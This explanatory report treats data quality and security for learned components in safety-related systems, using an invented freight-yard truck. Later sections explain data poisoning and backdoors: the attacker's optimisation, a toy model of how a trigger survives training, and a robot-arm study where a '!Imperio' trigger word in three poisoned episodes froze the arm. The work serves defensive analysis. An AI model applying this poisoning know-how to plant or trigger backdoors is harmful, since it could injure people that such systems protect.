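# Data quality as a security issue for AI components in safety-related systems

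## What is data quality in a safety-related system, and why is it a security matter?

A safety-related system is one whose failure could injure people, or one that exists to prevent such injury. Examples include railway signalling, emergency shut-down systems in chemical plants, pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. Some of these systems now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Data quality is how well data suit the purpose they are used for. In a system with a learned component, it affects safety because wrong or missing data can produce wrong behaviour. It also affects cyber security because someone who can alter the data can alter the behaviour. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a London-based professional body, makes both points in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional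 Safety* (2024), its guidance for senior managers.

### Functional safety in brief

The engineering discipline behind such systems is functional safety, and its basic international standard is IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *Overview of IEC 61508 & Functional Safety* (IEC, 2022) describes functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. Engineers start from a hazard and specify a safety function, which is the action needed to prevent the harm. In one IEC example, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar.

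They then decide how dependable that action has to be. The standard defines four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. A SIL 1 function cuts the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a SIL 4 function cuts it by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. If an accident that kills one person would otherwise happen about once in ten years, a SIL 1 function with a reduction factor of 80 reduces that to about once in 800 years.

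Every failure is either a random hardware failure or a systematic failure. A random hardware failure comes from wear or some other degradation and happens at an unpredictable time. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, glosses it as "your kit breaks". A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as an error in the specification or the software, and goes away only when somebody changes the design, the procedure or whatever else contains the cause. According to the standard, which Ladkin quotes, engineers can put a reasonably accurate rate on random hardware failures but not on systematic ones, because the events that lead to systematic failures are hard to predict.

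Systematic failures are common. The IEC's overview cites a British Health and Safety Executive study of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause lay in the specification in 44% of them, and in more than 60% the fault was present before the system entered service. The sample is small, but the pattern is clear enough. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work of the International Labour Organization, already counted two kinds of bad data, incorrect sensor inputs and erroneous data entry, among systematic faults when the IEC's standard was still a proposal.

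### Behaviour that comes from data

In conventional software, engineers derive the code from the safety requirement step by step and can trace each part back to it. The developers of a learned component write the learning procedure, and the training data determine the details. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) says that the data encode the requirements the model should embody. A defect in the training data is therefore similar to a defect in the specification, the source of the largest share of the British incidents.

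A data fault is also harder to find. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners, nine of them in automotive and safety-critical AI. One described a "pixel to torque" problem, in which engineers struggle to tell whether the camera image, the training data or the model's internals caused a vehicle to do the wrong thing. Another called a trained driving model "just a bunch of tensors", meaning arrays of numbers with no reasoning to trace.

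For functions that work continuously, safety standards set target rates between one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and one in a billion hours, depending on the integrity level. The IET thinks tests alone are unlikely to demonstrate such rates for a learned component, so some of the confidence in it has to come from the data.

In an invented example, a driverless truck moves trailers around a freight yard. Its camera component has one safety function, which is to stop the truck when a person is in its way. The developers trained the component on 100,000 images from 20 cameras, and each image has a label that marks any person in it. In 2,000 of the images (2%), a worker is crouching, perhaps to look at a tyre or a coupling.

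### Four kinds of data, four sets of inputs

The IET classifies data by use. Developers use training data to teach the component; for the yard truck, these are the 100,000 labelled images. They evaluate the component on test data, which must be independent of the training data, or they cannot tell whether it works on new images. Input data are the live camera frames that determine whether the truck brakes. Experience data are what the trucks record in service. If the developers later retrain the component on experience data, a dirty or tampered camera can harm the next version as well as the current one.

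A second division, which the IET takes from Ashmore and colleagues, distinguishes four sets of inputs that can reach the component.

| Set of inputs | What belongs to it | In the yard-truck example |
|---|---|---|
| Input domain | Everything the software can accept | Any grid of pixels of the right size, pure noise included |
| Operational domain | What normal operation brings, with its environment | Rain, low sun, a crouching worker, a fly on the lens |
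| Failure domain | What faults elsewhere in the system bring | Frames taken through a cracked lens or by a dying sensor |
| Adversarial domain | What an attacker brings | A printed pattern that hides a worker, a forged video feed |

The examples of the fly and the cracked lens come from Ashmore and colleagues. A fly is part of the environment, and an outdoor camera has to work despite flies, whereas a crack is a change in the state of the system.

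The last three sets all lie inside the first, which is enormous. A small grey-scale image of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take 256 to the power of 65,536 forms, a number with almost 158,000 digits. Nearly all of them look like static. No training set can cover the input domain evenly, so developers have to know which regions matter. Coverage is the extent to which the data contain the conditions that the component will meet, including rare and dangerous ones.

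Each set also requires different evidence. For the failure domain, engineers can examine the system's architecture to find which faults could affect the model's input. Some faulty data may never reach the model, because the system may discard frames from a camera that has failed its built-in test. For the operational domain, engineers need to know the yard and keep monitoring it, because seasons and ageing sensors change the incoming data over time, which is called drift. An input unlike anything in the training data is called out-of-distribution, and it can come from any of the three sets.

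The adversarial domain is harder to cover than the others. In evasion, an attacker changes a live input so that a correctly trained component gives a wrong output. In spoofing, an attacker feeds a sensor a false signal that looks real. Engineers can test their component against known methods, but Ashmore and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out methods nobody has thought of yet.

The sets also lack clear boundaries. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on camera-guided aircraft landing, maps the causes of failure onto the space of possible images and finds that many causes do not occupy a distinct region. An engineer can rarely tell from the image alone why the component got it wrong. The paper gives the example of adversarial attacks, where people notice nothing odd about the altered image.

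### Fitness for use, at the source and in the content

Safety and AI researchers both define data quality as fitness for use, a definition taken from older work on data management, so the same data can be good for one purpose and bad for another. The yard's 100,000 images might be excellent for counting trailers but teach a component too little about crouching workers. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of a data set that contains only German road signs. Even if every picture is sharp and every label is correct, the set is wrong for a vehicle on British roads.

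There are two places to look for trouble. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems*, reviewed 27 studies and sorted 16 recurring concerns into two groups:

- Source quality covers five concerns about where data come from and what happens to them on the way: their origin, the record of later changes, tampering, the way people merge and curate them, and the condition of the sensors.
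- Content quality covers the other eleven, which concern the data themselves: whether values and labels are right, whether anything is missing or out of date, and whether the whole set still matches the conditions of use.

In the freight yard, condensation behind the glass of one camera is a source problem, while a missing label on a crouching worker is a content problem. A source problem can become a content problem, because a degrading sensor eventually delivers wrong values, and by then people may be looking only at the values. But data with a clean history can still have wrong content. A provenance check, which tests data against the record of their origin and handling, can pass a label that was already wrong when someone entered it.

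Researchers have paid more attention to content quality than to source quality. Of the 27 studies, 24 address content and 16 address the source, with many covering both. This imbalance is a concern for security because an attack on training data happens at the source and may change the content only slightly.

### Why integrity and availability come first

Security specialists usually define data security by three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data, integrity means that nobody has altered the data without authority, and availability means that the data are there when the system needs them. Confidentiality often comes first in office computing, but the IET puts integrity and availability ahead of it for safety applications because the system needs both to perform its safety functions.

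With the yard truck, for example, a thief who copies all 100,000 images harms the company, and perhaps the privacy of its workers, but the truck still stops for people. Someone who alters the labels before training may produce a truck that fails to stop for them. Someone who blocks the camera feed removes the input that the stop function needs, and the truck's design determines what happens next. If the truck halts whenever frames stop arriving, work is delayed but nobody is hurt. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, follow the IEC in calling this a safe failure. If the truck keeps driving, it is a dangerous failure.

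Confidentiality still matters. The IET warns that details of a system's design and data help an attacker pick inputs that the component will get wrong. An attacker with the stolen images would see, for instance, how few crouching workers the training data contain.

Data quality and security have integrity in common. Ashmore and colleagues ask developers to protect data sets against "unintentional and unauthorised changes", and they list this under accuracy, alongside sensor precision and labelling errors. They add that the usual tools for controlling software changes may not handle the volume of machine-learning data well, and that much of this data is not text.

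### One wrong record, three causes

Suppose one of the 2,000 images of crouching workers is labelled "no person". A failing disk may have flipped the bit that stores the label. An annotator may have mistaken the crouched figure for a pile of sacks. Or someone with access to the label file may have changed it on purpose, which is data poisoning. The image and label are identical in all three cases, so finding the cause requires other evidence, such as the disk's error log, the annotator's other work, or the list of people who could write to the file.

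Honest mistakes of this sort are routine. In an interview, an engineer told Gopinath and colleagues about misplaced lane markings in laser-scanner data. The error "cannot be checked by the sanity check script", and the team cannot inspect every label by hand.

The cause of a wrong record determines which other records are likely to be wrong. If a storage fault falsifies 100 of the 100,000 labels at random, about two will be among the 2,000 for images of crouching workers, an error rate of 0.1% in that group. An attacker who wants the truck to miss crouching workers will falsify 100 labels in that group, or 5%. The error rate for the whole data set is 0.1% in both cases, so a limit on that rate would not distinguish the attack from the fault.

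Whether a failure rate is meaningful also depends on the cause of the failure. Engineers can measure how often a type of disk corrupts data and use that rate in their calculations. Systematic faults are harder to quantify. Lundteigen and Rausand explain that such a fault can go unnoticed until a triggering condition arises, and that it then recurs whenever the condition does. They add that if the condition occurs at random, one can argue that the failures are random too. Suppose the truck's component misses a crouching worker only when the sun is low and the yard is wet, which happens on a few days a year. The frequency of those conditions then gives at least a rough frequency for the failure.

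An attacker removes the basis for the concession. Someone who knows a condition that makes the component fail, and can create it, will do so when a worker is in front of the truck, and can repeat it the next day. How often the component failed in the past therefore doesn't predict how often it will fail under attack. Analysts can still judge how capable and motivated an attacker might be, but they can't derive that judgement from observed frequencies, as they can a disk's failure rate.

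Honest mistakes can do damage as concentrated as an attacker's. An annotator who misreads the instructions, for example, may leave out every crouching figure in a batch. But a mistake affects the dangerous images only by chance, and it stays corrected once somebody fixes it, whereas an attacker who loses one way in can look for another. Duplicate equipment, the standard remedy for random faults, helps little against either mistakes or attacks, because two components trained on the same false labels will tend to miss the same worker. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure.

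Under IEC 61508, the mistake and the attack both count as systematic failures, because every failure other than a random hardware failure does. In the draft third edition, however, the IEC sets binding requirements on malevolent action only for the hazard and risk analysis, and refers readers to separate security standards for the rest. The same false label can therefore be a matter for the safety team or the security team, depending on whether it came from a mistake or an attack, and neither team is likely to know which when the label is first found.

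## How do errors and gaps in training data make a component unsafe, and easier to attack?

A false label has the same effect on training whether an annotator or an attacker put it there, so this section starts with the simplest case, in which there is no attacker.

Developers train a component by adjusting its internal numbers until the average loss is low:

L = (1/N) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the component, xᵢ is one training image, yᵢ is its label, and the loss is a number that grows as the output moves away from the label. For the yard truck, N is 100,000.

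### What an average leaves out

Crouching workers account for 2,000 of the 100,000 terms in that sum. Suppose, for simplicity, that the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A component that misses every crouching worker and gets everything else right has an average loss of 0.02, or 98% accuracy. Suppose instead that an adjustment during training lowers the error rate on the other 98,000 images by half a percentage point and raises the error rate on crouching workers by 20 points. The adjustment removes 490 errors and adds 400, so the average loss falls and training moves the component in that direction.

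Large networks can often avoid this trade because they have enough capacity to fit every training image, including rare ones. But they may do so by memorising. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) uses a measure called self-influence, which compares how likely a model is to get an example right with and without that example in its training set. Rare examples score high because the model learns little about them from the rest of the data. A component can therefore detect all 2,000 crouching workers in its training images and still miss a new one in the yard.

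The training loss is a sum over the training images, so a case missing from the data does not affect it. Two components that give the same outputs on all 100,000 images have the same loss, even if only one of them would stop for a crouching worker on wet ground in low sun. The network's design and chance during training determine which of the two the developers get. Adding another 100,000 images taken on dry afternoons would not change this.

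Developers can give rare images more weight. If each crouching image counts ten times, these images make up about 17% of the total weight (20,000 of 118,000 units). Weighting does not help with cases that are missing from the data, and any wrong label on a crouching image also counts ten times.

Some systems can also steer towards situations that their training data covers poorly. A world model is a learned component that predicts the outcome of each possible action so that a planner can choose one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that the planner can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If the model was trained on too little data about one corner of the yard and wrongly predicts that it is clear, the planner may route the truck through it.

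The best-known fatal crash of an automated test car is weak evidence for a data fault, because the investigators' findings concern design and supervision. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier track at each switch, so it could not predict her path. More training images of people pushing bicycles might have steadied the classification, but the design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The Board gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road, and it also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision.

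### Wrong labels

The training loss compares the component's output with the label, even when the label is wrong. If an annotator overlooks a worker in an image, training penalises a correct detection of that worker as a false alarm. With enough of these omissions, the component learns to overlook similar people.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) measured how common wrong labels are in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five paid workers reviewed each flagged example that the team checked. The team counted a label as wrong when fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches. These figures are lower bounds because nobody checked the labels the algorithm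 did not flag.

Label errors in a test set can also lead a developer to choose the worse component. Larger networks reproduced the systematic errors more closely than smaller ones, which raised their scores on the original labels and lowered them on the corrected ones.

For driving, the most direct evidence comes from KITTI, a standard set of street images taken from a car. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) re-annotated the pedestrians in 1,497 of the images, collecting about 48 answers per box on average. The original annotations contained 896 pedestrians. On a strict count, 97 more were missing and 109 had badly placed boxes, which makes 18% of the enlarged total. On the loosest count the share was 49%, but this includes tiny figures and areas that KITTI's makers had marked "don't care", so the strict count is the fairer measure of annotators'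 mistakes.

A follow-up suggests that detectors learn these omissions. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated all seven KITTI object classes and tested six detectors against both sets of labels, using average precision, a score out of 100 that falls with missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes. One detector trained on the original KITTI labels, YOLOv8-L, fell from 74.7 to 26.7 on the new ones, and two others fell by about 39 and 51 points. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some detections counted as false alarms under the original labels were real objects. Changed conventions about what to annotate and how to draw the boxes may explain part of the difference, so YOLOv8-L's 48-point drop doesn't directly measure how many road users it missed.

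Medical labels can go wrong before any annotator sees the image. Many chest X-ray collections use software to extract diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) compared such labels for enlarged hearts with expert readings of the images and found substantial disagreement. The main cause was reporting practice, and extraction errors played a smaller part. For instance, a radiologist looking for pneumonia might leave an enlarged heart out of the report, and better extraction software could not recover the omission. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), deep learning models are especially prone to learning such mistakes instead of the disease.

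Wrong labels are also more common among difficult cases. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of pictures that image classifiers tend to get wrong, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 32% of the 5,464 images audited from it had no correct label. Northcutt's team, using a different method, found label errors in about 6% of the general ImageNet test images. A yard team that collects every frame its component gets wrong should also expect a mix of dangerous cases and annotation mistakes.

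### Correct labels, wrong lesson

Training can also go wrong when every label is correct, because learning to use any feature that predicts the label in the training data lowers the loss, whether or not the feature will still predict it in service.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the standard case, a model for predicting a patient's risk of death from pneumonia. Hospitals wanted to know which patients they could safely treat at home. A rule-learning program learned the rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk. The records showed this pattern because hospitals tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment brought their death rate below average. A hospital that used the rule to send these patients home would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk.

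People noticed the problem because they could read the rule. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but the researchers could not tell what else it had learned, so they decided not to use it on patients, which makes the case a near miss. More records from the same hospitals would only have made the false rule look better supported.

Suppose every worker in the training images for the freight yard wears a yellow vest. A component that just detects yellow vests would score almost perfectly on those images but miss a visiting driver in a dark coat.

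Monitoring in service may not reveal such a fault. Gopinath and colleagues conclude from their review of embedded systems that early data problems can become part of the training baseline and then be hard to detect at runtime. For example, if every worker in the baseline wears a vest, nothing in it shows that vests are the wrong cue.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the training data. It inflates the test results without making the component worse.

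Camera footage can easily put near-identical images in both the training and test sets. Suppose the 2,000 crouching images come from 100 incidents, each filmed as 20 consecutive frames, and the developers put a random fifth of all frames in the test set. A test frame has no near-duplicate in the training set only if the other 19 frames of its incident also land in the test set, and the chance of that is about 0.2¹⁹, or one in 20 trillion. The test then mostly measures whether the component has memorized the 100 incidents. To find out how it handles a new incident, the developers have to keep all the frames from each incident in the same set.

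Barz and Denzler (2020), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found near-duplicates in the training data for 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% in CIFAR-100, two widely used sets of small colour pictures. When they replaced the duplicates with new images, classifiers scored lower. Near-duplicates can be less obvious in medicine. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for cleaning collections of skin images, counts two photographs of the same lesion from different angles as near-duplicates.

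Leakage of training data into the test set does the most harm with rare cases, because a network is most likely to memorise those. If a memorised case is duplicated in the test set, the network can answer correctly from memory, and this looks the same as recognising a new case.

### How wrong labels help an attacker

An attacker can search for these defects. For wrong labels, a theory about evasion by very small changes to an input also offers a reason why the search should succeed.

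Suppose an attacker can change each pixel of a live image by a small fixed amount. The ordinary error is the share of unaltered inputs that the component gets wrong. The adversarial error is the share of inputs for which at least one permitted change produces a wrong output. The ordinary error can be close to zero while the adversarial error is close to one.

Sanyal's team explain how noisy labels cause this gap. A component that fits a training image of a worker wrongly labelled "no person" must output "no person" for that image, even if it outputs "person" for all the images around it. This creates a region of wrong outputs that can be so small that test images almost never fall into it by chance, but an attacker can alter a nearby image so that it does.

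Their theorem gives the number of training images at which such pockets are within reach of most inputs. In a simple case, the inputs fall into 100 equally common neighbourhoods, each containing only one true class, and a random 1% of labels are wrong. All 100 neighbourhoods will contain at least one wrong label, with 95% probability, once the training set reaches

(100 / 0.01) × ln(100 / 0.05) ≈ 76,000 images.

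If a classifier fits all the labels and the attacker's permitted change spans a neighbourhood, every input is vulnerable, whatever the classifier's design.

In experiments on handwritten digits, Sanyal and colleagues gave a random share of the training images random labels. As that share grew, adversarial error rose sharply and ordinary error much more slowly. In a simplified version with two digits, most of the successful attack images lay close to mislabelled training images of the opposite class, as the explanation predicts. The network fitted the wrong labels late in training, so stopping early left fewer pockets of error. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) adds another possible mechanism. Three image networks relied more on fine detail when trained on noisier labels, and small changes disturb fine detail most easily.

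*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) extends the theorem to almost any distribution of inputs, but also shows that it guarantees little at realistic dataset sizes. Real images don't fall into 100 neat neighbourhoods. For digits of 784 pixels, the theorem would need roughly 10⁷⁸⁴ training images, yet experiments show the effect with about 50,000. Paleka and Sanyal suspect that neural networks make the pockets much wider than they need to be. The theory explains why pockets exist, but the evidence for their size comes from experiments.

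They also found that random wrong labels guarantee at least half the vulnerability that a poisoner could guarantee with the same share of labels, if the attacker may make changes twice as large and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor. In principle, careless annotation could therefore create much of the vulnerability that deliberate poisoning would.

Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, about 9% of them wrong, and the networks were almost as robust as those trained on clean labels. The same share of random errors did more harm, because the human errors were concentrated on unusual images, which have few similar images nearby that a wrong label could make vulnerable. But this result is an average over the whole test set, so it doesn't show how vulnerable the unusual images themselves are, such as an image of a crouching worker in a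 safety-related system.

The usual defence, adversarial training, can make the component worse at recognising the same group. Developers attack the images during training so that the component learns to resist. Sanyal's team tried this on digits after giving 15% of them random labels. The hardened network did not fit 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. On ordinary data, however, such networks also failed to fit rare images with correct labels, because a rare image, like a mislabelled one, does not match its neighbours. In one series of experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered test images fell from 95% to 82% as the training attacks grew stronger. Hardening the truck's camera against attack could therefore make it worse at seeing crouching workers when nobody is attacking.

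### How scarce data help an attacker

A component trained on correctly labelled examples can still be vulnerable if there are too few of them. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple model with two classes.

Suppose a component sorts images of 65,536 pixels into two classes. In one class, the true value of each pixel is +1 or −1 in a fixed pattern, and in the other, the signs are reversed. Each image also has random noise, with a typical size of 10 per pixel. The component averages its training examples into a template and checks whether a new image matches it.

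A template built from one training example is enough for an error rate below 1%, because each of the 65,536 pixels contributes a little information. But the template is mostly noise: its values have an average size of about 8, of which only 1 is real signal. An attacker who shifts every pixel slightly against the template exploits its noise as well as its signal. A shift of one eighth per pixel therefore cancels the typical score, although it is only an eightieth of the noise already in the image. With 100 examples, much of the template's noise averages out, and the attacker needs a shift of about 0.86 per pixel.

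In general, the number of training examples needed for robustness in this model grows with the square of the attacker's shift and with the square root of the number of pixels. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. They saw a similar gap in practice. On CIFAR-10, a network trained to resist attacks got about 87% of unaltered test images right but only 47% under attack, although it had fitted the training images under attack. On a large set of house-number photographs, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did.

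How much extra data robustness requires depends on the kind of data, though. In a second model, whose pixels are either black or white, rounding each pixel removes the attacker's change, and one example is again enough. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that in the worst case over all distributions, robust learning needs no more data than accurate learning, apart from a constant factor. This is compatible with the result from Schmidt's team, because accurate learning already needs many examples on the hardest distributions, and the team chose a distribution where it needs few.

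So no general formula gives the number of images needed for robustness. Collecting more images is not always a quick remedy either. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved for simple models, in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, that extra data can at first widen the gap between robust and standard training. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) showed, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, that much of the extra data does not need labels, since a component can learn to keep its answer steady under small changes without knowing the right answer. This is some help to a yard with plenty of video and few annotators.

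### Rare groups are cheap to corrupt

If a component cannot tell the images in a group apart, it minimizes its average loss by giving them all the majority label. An attacker would have to falsify just over half of the group's labels to reverse its answer.

| Group in the yard data | Images | Labels to reverse the majority | Share of all 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing workers (assumed number) | 30,000 | 15,001 | 15% |
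| Crouching workers | 2,000 | 1,001 | 1% |
| Crouching, wet ground, low sun (assumed number) | 40 | 21 | 0.02% |

Real networks also learn from similar images outside the group, so these numbers are only a guide. An attacker who plants a backdoor can add a trigger so that the poisoned images don't compete with correctly labeled ones. But the arithmetic also applies to honest mistakes, and one annotator could mislabel 21 images by accident in an afternoon.

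Existing errors also make deliberate ones harder to detect. Suppose inspectors check 200 of the 2,000 crouching images at random. If the labels were perfect before an attacker falsified 21 of them, the inspectors would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one, and a single wrong label would be alarming. If 3% of the labels were already wrong, the inspectors would expect six errors in the sample without an attack and about eight with one. Chance alone commonly shifts the count by two or three, so the count would be almost no help in detecting the attack.

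Automatic tools for finding bad labels have trouble with real errors. On Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, the best method that Penquitt and colleagues tested in 2026 found 44% of the label errors, and only 28% of its warnings were correct. These tools usually rely on a trained model, and *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) notes that they miss more errors when bad labels have degraded that model. An attacker can exploit this by choosing which labels to change. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) treats ordinary human error as the special case in which the adversary has no strategy.

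### Which defects an attacker can use

A defect is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can find it and bring about the conditions that expose it. Anyone can exploit the yellow vest defect by hanging vests on a fence to stop every truck in the yard, which is an attack on availability. Making a truck fail to detect a worker is harder, because somebody has to get the worker to take off the vest. An attacker can't create low sun on wet ground but can wait for it. An outsider can exploit the asthma rule only if they can alter patient records. Leakage doesn't itself create a weakness to attack, but it may keep the developers from noticing one.

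Attackers would find it harder to exploit the pockets around wrong labels in a yard than in a laboratory. In the experiments on digits and CIFAR pictures, the attacker knows the network fully and changes exact pixel values. Someone with access to the truck's video feed might manage that, but an attacker using a printed pattern has to contend with distance, angle and weather. The experiments don't show how much wrong labels in the training data would help an attacker under those conditions.

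There is less evidence from systems that can injure people. Gopinath and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of embedded systems. Three deal with label quality and five with whether the data cover the conditions of use.

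## What can an attacker do by changing training data, and how little is enough?

The attacks described so far mostly exploit faults that were already in the data. In data poisoning, an attacker creates the fault by adding, changing or removing training data to alter what the component learns. Ruining a component's overall accuracy seems to require poisoning a large share of the training set, but a few poisoned records can be enough to teach it a hidden response to a signal the attacker chooses.

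### Three aims

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, reviewed more than 100 papers on poisoning and sorted the attacks by aim.

Indiscriminate poisoning degrades the whole component. In the freight yard, an attacker might falsify labels throughout the data until the truck confuses people with shadows and stacked pallets. This is an attack on availability, because it makes the component unusable. The developers would probably notice the problem before the component left the workshop. Most published attacks of this type on deep networks assume that the attacker can alter a large part of the training set. Cinà and colleagues doubt that many attackers could, and leave open whether such attacks can seriously damage deep networks in practice. One variant is harder to notice because it slows the component down without reducing its accuracy. Such a delay is as bad as a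 wrong answer for a safety function with a deadline, such as the valve that must open within two seconds.

Targeted poisoning changes the output for cases that the attacker picks in advance and leaves other outputs unchanged. The target can be a single image or a whole group, such as crouching workers. The attacker doesn't alter the live input but waits for a chosen case to occur. In some versions, every label is correct, but the attacker alters training images so that the network's internal representation of them nearly matches that of the target. The changes are so slight that an annotator would still label the images the same way. These versions suit fine-tuning, in which developers use a smaller data set to adapt a network that somebody else has trained. If fine-tuning also changes the layers that produce the representation, the match disappears and the attack tends to fail.

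A backdoor is behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) describes the classic example, a traffic-sign classifier that reads ordinary stop signs correctly but reports a speed limit when a stop sign has a yellow sticker on it. A trigger can also be a faint pattern spread over the whole image, or an ordinary object such as a pair of sunglasses. The attack works only if the poisoned data gets into training and the trigger later appears in front of the sensor. If the trigger is an everyday object, it may appear there without the attacker's involvement.

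### Two nested problems

A poisoner can influence the component's parameters only by changing the data that developers train it on. Finding the best poison therefore means solving an optimisation problem that has another one, training, inside it.

Let θ stand for the component's internal numbers, D for the clean training data, and P(δ) for the poisoned records after the attacker has made the changes δ. V is a set of ordinary examples on which the attacker judges the result, and L is the average loss. For an indiscriminate attack, the two problems are:

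- Attacker (outer problem): choose δ to maximise L(V, θ*).
- Developer (inner problem): θ* is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P(δ), θ), the loss on the clean and poisoned data together.

The attacker may choose only from a permitted set of changes, for example changes too small for an annotator to see.

For targeted poisoning and backdoors, the inner problem stays the same and the outer one becomes:

- Attacker: choose δ to minimise L(V, θ*) + L(T, θ*).

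T pairs each case the attacker wants to change with the output the attacker wants. For a backdoor, every example in T contains the trigger. The first term favors attacks that keep the component accurate on ordinary inputs, which is also what the developer wants.

Solving the outer problem takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to train a network on each candidate change to find out exactly what it would do. Researchers therefore use approximations, or they train a substitute network on similar data and rely on the effect carrying over to the real one. Many backdoor attacks skip the outer problem. The attacker fixes a trigger in advance, and the network learns to respond to it during the developer's training. According to Cinà and colleagues, such attacks may work less well and be easier to spot than optimised ones, but they take far less computation. They also require almost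 no knowledge of the network, which makes them the more realistic threat for a yard operator.

### Why normal behaviour survives

A very simple detector shows how a component can learn a trigger without getting worse at its job. Suppose the truck's component computes a score

s = a + v × t

and reports a person when s is above zero. Here a is the evidence for a person in the image, t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't, and v is a number that training adjusts. A clearly visible worker gives a = 3.

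In clean images t is always 0, so v doesn't affect the output or the loss, and training on those images doesn't change v. Each poisoned image shows a worker and the trigger, with the label "no person". Training can fit these images by lowering v, which doesn't raise the loss on clean images. Lowering a for workers in general could also fit them, but would raise the loss on tens of thousands of correctly labelled images. Once v reaches −4, a worker still scores 3 without the trigger but scores −1 with it, and the truck doesn't detect them when the trigger is present.

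A large data set may not protect the same detector from a backdoor. Training goes through the images in turn and makes a small adjustment after each. If each poisoned image lowers v by 0.02, then 200 of them bring it to −4, whether there are 100,000 other images or 10 million, because no clean image moves v back. An attacker who wants to degrade the whole component has to shift a, and every clean image of a worker pushes a the other way. That attacker needs to poison a certain share of the data, while an attacker who plants a backdoor may need only a fixed number of records.

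Real networks don't store a trigger in a separate term, so the separation is never this clean. Cinà and colleagues (2024) point out that the attack requires a network flexible enough to learn both the original task and the backdoor. Large networks usually are, for the same reason that they can memorise rare images.

### One robot arm, 360 trials

*!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, July 2026) reports a test of a backdoor on a physical robot. smolVLA is a small, openly available model that takes two camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current joint positions, and outputs the next movements. The robot, a low-cost arm on a wooden bench, had to pick up a blue Lego brick from a random position and put it on a black square.

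An experienced operator recorded 400 episodes of the task, each 15 seconds long. The experimenters used 320 for training and held back 80. They then made a few poisoned episodes by starting the instruction with the invented word "!Imperio" and replacing the recorded movements with one fixed joint position. They trained three versions from the same clean base model, adding 0, 1 and 3 poisoned episodes to the 320 clean ones.

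Each version went through 120 trials, 360 in all. The experimenters gave three instructions in four forms each: without the trigger word, and with it at the front, in the middle or at the end. The arm attempted each form of each instruction ten times. An attempt succeeded if the brick was on the square within 30 seconds.

| Poisoned episodes | Share of training episodes | Success without the trigger | Success with the trigger |
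|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | 0.3% | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | about 50% | 0% |

With the trigger, these percentages correspond to 25, 6 and 0 successes in 90 trials. The trigger appeared only at the start of the instruction in the poisoned episodes, but it worked in every position.

Poisoning one episode caused a different failure from poisoning three. With one poisoned episode, the model's predicted movements on the held-back episodes stayed about as close to the operator's as before, scoring 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The arm still reached in roughly the right direction but seldom finished the job. With three, the score fell to 0.17 and the arm locked into the fixed position. Someone watching the clumsy or frozen arm might not suspect an attack.

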